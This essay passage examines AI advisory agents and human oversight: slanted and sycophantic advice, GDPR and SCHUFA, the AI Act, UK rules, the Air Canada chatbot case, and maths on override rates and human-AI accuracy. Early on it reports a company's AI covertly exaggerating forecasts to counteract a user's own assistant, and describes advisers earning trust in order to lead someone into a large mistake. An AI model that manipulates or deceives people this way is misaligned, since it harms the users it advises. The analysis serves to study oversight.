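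An adviser that wants repeat business has to protect its reputation, and users notice some differences between chatbots. Users found Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. But investors whom the "neutral" chatbot had steered to the worse fund still rated its advice 3.75 out of 5, compared with 4.08 among those it had steered to the better one. A firm watching its ratings might miss a gap that small. Reputation also does more to limit how often an adviser gives bad advice than how much harm the advice does each time. As in chess, an adviser can gain trust by giving good advice on small matters, then use that trust to lead someone into one large mistake.

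A second adviser with different interests can expose a slant in the first one's advice, but the first may adjust its advice to offset the second's. Suppose an employee's own assistant forecasts sales of 100 units, the company's AI is meant to get the employee to forecast 150, and the employee usually averages the two forecasts. The company's AI can get that result by forecasting 200. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a company's AI does something similar in some rounds, counteracting the advice of a participant's personal AI without the participant being told. To prevent such offsetting, the employee could get the company's forecast before the company's AI can learn what the other adviser said.

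## When does the law treat a recommendation as a decision?

Bad advice often harms someone other than the person who received it. A bank that rejects an applicant because of a mistaken credit score loses one customer, while the applicant is denied a loan without having had a chance to question the score. Rules on automated decisions exist partly to protect such people. If they covered only machines that act directly, a firm could avoid them by having an employee approve whatever the machine recommended.

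### A credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if a contract requires them, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person explicitly consents.

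The EU's Court of Justice considered how this applies to advice in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some data she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

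The judges had to determine whether calculating the score was itself a decision. The GDPR doesn't define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The calculation was fully automated. Whether the score had a significant effect on OQ depended on how lenders used it, and the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, the judges held that producing it was an automated decision, even though another firm decided whether to lend.

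The judges wanted to close a gap in people's right to demand meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions they are subject to. If only the lender's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ that information, and the lender could not have supplied it, because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates a score.

Under the ruling, credit scoring of this kind is unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. The German court doubted that German law provided one, because that law regulates the use of scores and not their creation.

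In effect, whether the ruling applies depends on how often a bank follows the scores, regardless of how often they are wrong. A bank that follows them because they are excellent is therefore in the same position as one that never looks at anything else. This suits the purpose of the rule, because the applicant needs an explanation in both cases.

But a follow rate can be hard to interpret. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the score became a decision only because of a factual finding about how banks behaved. The same score could therefore be a decision when one bank buys it and only information when another does. An article on the legal site Mondaq raises the question of what "draws strongly" means in practice. Suppose a bank refuses 95% of applicants with low scores, but would have refused 70% of them anyway because of their incomes. Its follow rate for these applicants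 is 95%, but the score changes the outcome for only 25% of them.

Article 22 also protects only people. Supplier A is a company, so it has no right to an explanation under Article 22 if the purchasing manager's agent wrongly ranks it below supplier B.

### Advice under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act regulates many advisory systems before anyone has measured how strongly people rely on them. It lists sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and classes systems intended for them as high-risk. As the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor notes, a recruitment system can be high-risk even if it only supports a human recruiter.

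There is an exemption for systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including because they do not materially influence decisions. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a listed system can qualify if its intended task is one of the following:

- a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting patterns in earlier decisions, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
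- preparing for an assessment

Software that organises the information in CVs could be exempt from the high-risk category. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling includes using personal data to predict how well someone will perform at work. An agent that ranks job applicants this way therefore cannot be exempt, even if its developer describes the ranking as preparation.

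Preparatory work can still largely determine a decision, as the purchasing manager's report did. Choosing suppliers is not on the act's list, but a similar report on job or loan applicants could be just as influential.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make the exemption harder to misuse. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains that a provider, usually the developer, could not avoid the high-risk class just by requiring a person to be involved. Splitting a system into parts would not work either, because regulators would assess connected agents as a whole if their joint outputs materially influence a decision, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*.

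The draft guidelines also matter for general-purpose assistants. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose would include those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising promoted them. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission had scheduled the final version for the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

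Most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the act and was proposed in 2025, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Systems already on the market by the new dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

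The delay covers Article 14, on human oversight, which requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. That requirement is modest, since the physicians in Qazi and colleagues' study did worse with faulty advice despite their training. It also sets no limit on how much wrong advice overseers may follow. The 2026 amendments also weakened a duty that already applied. Firms previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who used AI understood it well enough, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

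### The British test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. The new rules, in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*. Chambers' *What did the UK mean by smart data use* explains that a decision is now solely automated if it is taken without "meaningful human involvement".

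The new law is also more permissive. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). Firms can make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and have a person intervene. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

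Those safeguards apply only when human involvement is not meaningful, so a firm that wrongly counts a token approval as meaningful deprives people of them. In the SCHUFA case, the judges asked how strongly lenders relied on the score and placed duties on the company that produced it. The British test instead depends on what people did when the decision was made, which usually means looking at the lender. If a lender's staff examine every application carefully but nearly always agree with the score, the lender might pass the British test, but the score could still be a decision under the EU ruling.

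Human involvement is meaningful only if it happens before the decision takes effect and the person has the authority to change the outcome, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. A firm could show this with time-stamped records and a written statement of reviewers' powers. It could also show that reviewers had information besides the recommendation and enough time to use it. Someone who approves 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

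How often reviewers override the system may also indicate whether its recommendation counts as a decision. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Several treat decisions as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Green objects that people tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse.

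Override rates can also mislead, because a reviewer with a higher rate can look more independent while doing far more damage. Suppose 10 of a system's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who rejects only those 10 has an override rate of 1%. A reviewer who rejects 100 at random has a rate of 10%, but on average catches only one mistake and reverses 99 correct recommendations.

A firm could get better evidence by adding some recommendations it knows to be wrong, as the experiments on overreliance did, and removing them before they affect anyone. If reviewers catch most of these while accepting most of the correct ones, their involvement is improving outcomes. The British act does not require such a test, but the results would be much stronger evidence than a signature on each file.

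### Who pays when the advice is wrong?

A person can also lose money by following advice directly. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It said customers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline later refused a refund.

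*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. This claim requires that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly gave false or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for what its chatbot said, but the tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

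The tribunal did not accept the link as a defence, because it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, or know which part to believe. People rarely open the sources behind an AI's answer, so treating the link as a complete defence would have left most customers without a remedy. The airline was also better placed to prevent the mistake, since correcting the chatbot once would protect every later customer.

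The case is a limited guide to other advisers. Small-claims decisions do not bind higher courts, and Air Canada failed to produce the contract terms it wanted to rely on, so a company with a clear disclaimer might do better. The chatbot gave its answer before ChatGPT's release, and the airline never explained how the chatbot worked. The airline was also using the chatbot to answer questions about its own tickets, whereas a developer whose general-purpose agent recommends supplier B is not selling the seals. The purchasing manager might also struggle to show that it was reasonable to sign a two-year contract without opening the certificate.

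Professionals usually have less protection than customers, because part of what they sell is their own judgement. Courts have penalised lawyers for citing precedents that a chatbot invented. Courts generally judge a doctor by what a competent colleague would have done, so following an AI's recommendation is not in itself a defence. A patient or client can therefore claim against the professional, who may have no way to recover the money from the developer.

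In the harm formula, e × w × (1 − s), the developer has the most control over how often the advice is wrong (e), while the professional and the employer have more control over w and s. If only the professional has to pay for the harm, the developer has little reason to reduce e.

### Does oversight protect people or shift the blame?

Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. The requirement reassures the public that a flawed system is safe and shifts responsibility from the leaders who adopted the system to the employees who operate it.

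In one of Green's examples, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that judges could consider scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, arguing that if the score may never change a sentence, there is no reason to show it to judges, and if it may, the court should have examined whether the program was accurate and fair enough. Unlike the EU judges in the SCHUFA case, the Wisconsin court treated the score as advice because the judge formally had discretion over the sentence.

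In another example, police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. With that error rate, even careful officers would often have acted on bad matches. If they had rejected nine in ten of the wrong matches and accepted all the right ones, about 70% of the matches they accepted would still have been wrong:

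(96 × 0.1) ÷ (96 × 0.1 + 4) ≈ 0.71

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify in writing why it needs it, provide evidence that people can oversee it effectively, and get public approval. The article concerns governments and predates today's language models. Its claim that people cannot reliably oversee algorithms fits many of the experiments on wrong advice, but reviewers who miss many errors can still stop some, as the radiologists did.

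One reply to Green is that a named responsible person gives those harmed a remedy. They can ask that person to reconsider the decision, and a court can examine what the person knew and did. OQ's difficulty was that SCHUFA pointed to the lender, who could not explain the score. Removing the oversight requirement could leave people with nobody to approach except a software supplier they have no contract with.

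The reply works only if the named person can change the outcome and the organisation pays for the harm. Moffatt got compensation from the airline without anyone having to identify an employee at fault. Responsibility also doesn't have to fall on the last person to see the recommendation. In Detroit, the officials who chose the system could have shared responsibility with the detective who used it.

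## How much risk does the human step remove, and how much does it only move?

Even a manager who signs every recommendation unread limits what an advisory agent can do. The agent may draft 500 orders overnight, but none goes out until the manager signs it in the morning. This protection comes from the way the work is organised, so it doesn't depend on the manager's skill or attention.

### Protection that needs no checking

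A person slows things down. If a fault affects every order, the number of bad orders before anyone discovers it is roughly

orders per day × days until discovery

Suppose an agent confuses packs with single seals, and the first delivery reveals the mistake after two days. By then, a direct agent that places 500 orders a day has placed 1,000 bad ones, while a manager who signs ten a day has signed 20. The manager's slower pace helps much less when a fault stays hidden. Supplier B's false certificate took four months to come to light, which is about 80 working days, and a manager signing ten orders a day would sign 800 in that time.

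The human step also limits volume only as long as each approval takes some time. A button that approves everything removes that limit, and pressure to keep up can weaken it, as at the software company where pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half.

A person acting on AI advice can act only within their own authority. A manager who may sign contracts up to £50,000 can't turn a faulty report into a £5 million contract, and has no password for the payroll system. An agent that acts directly is limited by its account's permissions, which may allow far more than the task needs. But an adviser can have more effect when its readers have more authority. The *MAHA Report* on children's health informed a national strategy, and whatever software helped write it needed no access to government systems.

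A delay between reading advice and acting on it also gives people time to reconsider. A manager who reads a report on Friday and signs on Monday may remember something over the weekend, or hear that the agent's developer has found a fault. Sometimes the action alone makes people hesitate. An engineer who can't judge whether a database is obsolete still knows that deleting it is permanent, and can make a copy first.

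Finally, a signature identifies someone who can be asked for reasons. That gives the signer a motive to take care and gives anyone harmed a person to approach. But, as Green argues, it can also shift blame away from the people who chose the system.

### What still gets through

Together, these protections remove most of the harm from actions that are very fast, repeated without limit or beyond anyone's authority. They also prevent many irreversible actions, at least when people can see that they are irreversible, but they do little about wrong beliefs and bad judgements. The purchasing manager, for example, signed one contract without hurrying and within the limits of the job, and waiting a week would not have changed the name on the certificate.

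One faulty report with many readers is a harder case, because the harm can add up even if each reader acts at a sensible pace. Suppose 50 buyers in different firms read the same report, and each has a 20% chance of rejecting its mistaken advice. About 40 will follow it. If their chances are independent, at least one buyer will almost certainly reject it, and even with ten readers the chance of that is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). This helps the others only if the person who objects can warn them before they act. If the readers share a blind spot, the chance that anyone objects is also lower than this calculation suggests.

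### Errors stopped and good advice rejected

For mistakes of judgement, the human step protects only as well as people can tell good advice from bad. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 recommendations, 980 right and 20 wrong, and people follow them at the rounded rates from Shaw and Nave's first puzzle experiment, 93% for right advice and 80% for wrong advice:

wrong recommendations rejected: 20 × 0.20 = 4

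right recommendations rejected: 980 × 0.07 ≈ 69

A direct agent would have carried out all 20 mistakes, while people advised by the agent carry out 16. The human step removes a fifth of this risk and moves the rest to the people who act. The firm also loses the benefit of about 70 good recommendations.

Since 69 ÷ 4 is about 17, the exchange is worthwhile only if stopping a wrong action is worth more than 17 times as much as losing a right one. That may well be true in purchasing. Rejecting a good supplier often means choosing the runner-up at a slightly higher price, while the uncertified seals all had to be replaced. But if both kinds of mistake cost the same, people would have to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones for the human step to pay:

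0.20 × e > 0.07 × (1 − e), so e > 0.07 ÷ 0.27 ≈ 26%

where e is the share of recommendations that are wrong.

The loss prevented also depends on which four errors people catch. If one of the 20 would cost as much as the other 19 together, catching it alone prevents half of the loss, while catching four of the others prevents only about a tenth. A firm may therefore gain more by having its staff focus on the largest decisions than by having them catch more errors.

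### When advice is better than no advice

The firm could also do without the agent altogether. In the same experiment, people solved 46% of the puzzles unaided, 71% when the available chatbot was right and 31% when it was wrong. Their average accuracy with the chatbot is therefore

0.71 × (1 − e) + 0.31 × e = 0.71 − 0.40 × e

This is higher than 0.46 when e is below 0.25 ÷ 0.40, or about 63%. By this measure, advice can be wrong more often than right and still help on average, because right advice adds 25 percentage points while wrong advice takes away only 15.

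The limit falls quickly if the errors that advice causes are more expensive than the ones it prevents. They might be, for instance, if people who make a mistake alone tend to be unsure and start with a trial order, while people with a confident report sign for two years. If an error caused by advice costs k times as much as an error prevented, the advice is worth having when

0.25 × (1 − e) > 0.15 × k × e, so e < 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.15 × k)

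| Cost of an error caused, compared with an error prevented | Advice helps if it is wrong less often than |
|---|---|
| The same | 63% |
| Twice as much | 45% |
| Ten times as much | 14% |
| A hundred times as much | 1.6% |

These rates come from short laboratory puzzles, and the calculations assume they stay constant whatever the adviser's error rate. They almost certainly wouldn't, because people would soon stop consulting an adviser that was wrong 63% of the time.

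With the same figures, we can compare the adviser with an agent that answers alone and is right in a share 1 − e of cases. The agent alone does better than people with its advice when

1 − e > 0.71 − 0.40 × e, so e < 0.29 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 48%

So if all errors are equally bad, an agent that is wrong less than 48% of the time should answer alone, and people should ignore one that is wrong more than 63% of the time. Advice is the best of the three arrangements only between those rates, where the agent is about as accurate as the people it advises, and even then it improves accuracy by at most 3 or 4 percentage points.

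### When people and AI together beat the better of the two

One experiment with puzzles can't show how general this is. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare tasks scored on different scales, it used Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

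On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from a single study, with the same design and the same AI accuracy, illustrate the difference:

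| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person received the AI's input and then made the final decision, as happens with an advisory agent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. People who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones, for example, have little basis for overruling the AI.

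The human step therefore adds the most accuracy where people needed the AI least, and it is most likely to reduce accuracy where the AI's advice is best.

The experiments in that review mostly used older kinds of AI, and the pattern was already uncertain in the newest ones. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update of their review in *AutoAnalysis*, limited to generative AI and drawing on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35, 95% CI −0.52 to −0.18). So there is no sign yet that language models have closed the gap, though we can't conclude that it has widened, because the two reviews' confidence intervals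 overlap.

The update's second comparison rests on far less evidence than the first, because only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone. Leaving out eight experiments with unusual results shrinks the gap to −0.20. The update also relied on AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. A model from another company matched 83% of the decisions about which papers to include, and the mismatches were mainly papers whose full text it couldn't open.

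"The better of the two" is also a demanding standard, because a firm has to choose an arrangement before it knows which will do better, and in some jobs the law doesn't allow it to leave the decision to the AI. Most importantly, both reviews measure average performance on the tasks the researchers chose. An experiment on hotel reviews, for example, doesn't test whether an agent could break into a payroll system, so a negative g doesn't reflect how the human step limits an agent's speed and authority.

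In the update, combinations of people and AI showed larger gains when each handled different parts of a task. This held whether the gains were measured against people alone or against the better of the two working alone. Only three experiments in the 2024 review had assigned the parts in advance. These comparisons are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways.

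Feedback may also matter. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that most experiments never told participants whether they had been right. Human–AI combinations tended to do better when participants got this feedback. Explanations were associated with a gain over the better of the human or the AI alone when people also got feedback, and with a loss when they didn't, perhaps because people who never learn how the advice turned out can't learn which explanations to believe.

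### Errors that overlap and errors that don't

A person can improve on an AI only by being right where it is wrong. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because people and AI models made systematically different errors that tended to cancel out.

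An invented example shows how much this is worth. Three diagnosticians, each right 80% of the time, decide by majority vote. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right 80% of the time, and two of them have contributed nothing.

An adviser can destroy this independence, because a doctor who sees its answer first may adopt its mistake. Even if the doctor doesn't, both may have relied on the same evidence. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model correlation neglect, in which people treat an AI's recommendation as independent of what they already know, although both come partly from the same information. For example, a manager who has read supplier B's brochure and then receives a report based on it may feel that two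 sources agree when there is only one.

A firm that wants a second judgement therefore needs to get it before the first one has spread, or from someone with other evidence.

### When overriding the AI costs accuracy

In medical diagnosis, an AI can now be much better than the person who would supervise it. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, announced in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and individual physicians worked through simulated cases in which they could ask for information and order tests before making a diagnosis.

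According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), Microsoft's system was right on 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right on 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

Nobody in these comparisons overrode the system, but the figures can illustrate how overriding could reduce accuracy. Of 100 complex cases, the system diagnoses 83 correctly. Suppose a physician sees each diagnosis, may replace it, and is right on 36% of the cases the system misses, as on the cases overall. Replacing all 17 wrong diagnoses would then correct about six. If the physician also replaced seven of the 83 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, overall accuracy would be lower than the system's alone.

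At the follow rates from the puzzle experiment, the physician would replace about three of the wrong diagnoses, correcting one of them, and about six of the right ones. Accuracy would fall from 83% to about 78%, which is still more than twice what physicians achieved without the system. Those follow rates come from lay people solving puzzles, so the exact fall means little, but the calculation shows that rejecting only a few right diagnoses is enough to lower accuracy. The assumed 36% is probably too high, because cases the system gets wrong may also be harder than average for people.

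Overriding the AI can help much more when the human and the AI are closer in ability. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports a different study, in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases and physicians in 55%. By the same reasoning, a physician could correct up to 18 of the model's 33 misses in every 100 cases. If the physician corrected all 18, overriding would do net harm only if it also replaced more than 18 good diagnoses with wrong ones.

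This evidence doesn't justify removing physicians from hospitals. Microsoft compared its system with individual physicians, not specialist teams, and a simulation can't show whether patients would have done better. Somebody also has to examine the patient, notice when the record is wrong and explain the risks of a treatment. A physician may be more useful for those tasks than for judging the final diagnosis.

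Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. If physicians reach their own view first, the study could supply the missing figure for how often they are right when the system is wrong.

### Choosing who decides which cases

A hospital or firm can use different arrangements for different cases. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026), a study led from MIT, sets out a rule for assigning each case to the AI, to a person with AI advice or to a person alone.

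In the first stage of a fact-checking experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false. For each statement, they saw GPT-4o's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, could win another $20 by lottery, and were told after each statement whether it was true.

The researchers had first calibrated the AI's probabilities, so that about 70% of the statements it rated at 70% really were true. Calibration makes the AI's accuracy on a given statement easy to calculate. If it rates a statement 81% likely to be true, calling the statement true will be right 81% of the time. If it rates a statement at 24%, calling it false will be right 76% of the time. In general, with a probability of x, automation is right with probability

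max(x, 1 − x)

The designer otherwise needs only V(x), the share of statements people judge correctly when they see the probability x. The rule is to automate a case when max(x, 1 − x) exceeds V(x) and otherwise leave it to a person. V(x) already reflects how people respond to the advice, whether they trust it, ignore it or stop paying attention, so the designer doesn't need to explain why they respond that way.

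| AI's probability that the statement is true | Correct if the AI decides | Correct if people see the probability and decide | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The rule left statements that the AI rated between 33% and 69% likely to be true to people and automated the rest. On the automated ones, people would have done better by following the AI. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that participants gave the AI about the right weight but had too much confidence in what they had found out themselves. Participants also made less effort when the AI's rating was more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%.

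That is compatible with Shaw and Nave, whose participants followed the chatbot too readily, because people can follow most of an adviser's wrong answers and still reject too many of its right ones, as happened with the 1,000 recommendations. The fact-checkers also saw a probability instead of a confident answer, and could look the statement up.

From the first stage, the researchers predicted how accurate each arrangement would be:

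| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| AI decides where it is confident; people decide the rest without seeing its probability | 74.8% |
| AI decides where it is confident; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% |

A second experiment with new participants tested the four arrangements that involve people, along with a simplified three-level signal. All the results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. The difference between the best two arrangements was too small to detect. Dividing the statements between people and AI therefore produced nearly all of the benefit, and giving people AI advice on their share, where the AI was unsure, added almost nothing.

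When a person had to decide every case, AI advice raised predicted accuracy from 67.3% to 73.5%. The AI alone was about as accurate, so requiring a human decision sacrificed little accuracy here. It could sacrifice much more with a better AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best policy would still have people decide a substantial, though much smaller, share of the statements, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide them all.

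The rule can also account for how much harm a mistake does, and small differences in harm can change its result. On statements the AI rates at 81%, it makes 19 mistakes in 100 and people make 21. If a mistake by a direct agent does over about 11% more harm than the same mistake by a person, for example because nobody can stop it in time, the person is the better choice (21 ÷ 19 ≈ 1.11). Such a difference could easily decide the choice for a bank transfer, though it may not matter for a fact-check that a website can correct the next day.

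Few firms could apply the rule to a deep-research agent today. Calibrating the AI's confidence and estimating V(x) requires many similar cases with known outcomes. A bank can use thousands of past loan applications, but a manager who chooses three suppliers a year has too few cases. A fourteen-page report also rarely comes with a single probability that its conclusion is right.

### The same task with and without the power to act

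Suppose the machine maker can use the same agent either to recommend suppliers and orders or to place the orders itself.

| | Direct agent | Advisory agent |
|---|---|---|
| It confuses packs with single seals | Can place hundreds of bad orders before morning | A person signs a few before the first delivery |
| It proposes a contract ten times the usual size | Signs it if its account allows | Needs somebody with the authority to sign |
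| It decides an old supplier database is obsolete | Deletes it if it has the tool | A person has to delete it, and can copy it first |
| It credits supplier B with another firm's certificate | Orders from B | The manager probably orders from B |
| Somebody has slanted its rankings | Buys from the favoured supplier | The manager probably does too, and may defend the choice |
| Its recommendation is right | Carries it out | The manager sometimes rejects it |
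| Seals run out on a Saturday | Reorders at once | The order waits until Monday |
| Something goes wrong | The firm has to explain what its agent did | The person who signed may take the blame |
| How widely the firm uses it | Fear of accidents may restrict it to routine orders | It may seem safe enough for almost anything |

The last row can reverse the comparison. If people follow 80% of wrong recommendations, each wrong recommendation causes on average 20% less harm than the same error by a direct agent. But if the firm uses the adviser for 25% more decisions of the same kind, the total harm is the same, since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1.

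The additional decisions may also be harder. Suppose the firm would let a direct agent handle only 100 routine orders a month, of which it gets 2% wrong. Because advice seems safe, the firm asks the adviser about the same 100 orders and also about 50 unusual contracts, which it gets wrong 10% of the time. The direct agent makes two mistakes, while the adviser makes seven, and people act on five or six of those.

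None of the studies described here measured how much more people use an AI because it can only advise, so the size of this effect is unknown. Whether more use is worse depends on how the staff would have handled the contracts without the advice. If they would have got 15% of the unusual contracts wrong, they would have made seven or eight mistakes on just those 50, and the firm is better off with the advice. If they would have got 5% wrong, or would have asked a specialist, the firm is probably worse off. A firm that counts only mistakes per recommendation could not tell which case it was in.
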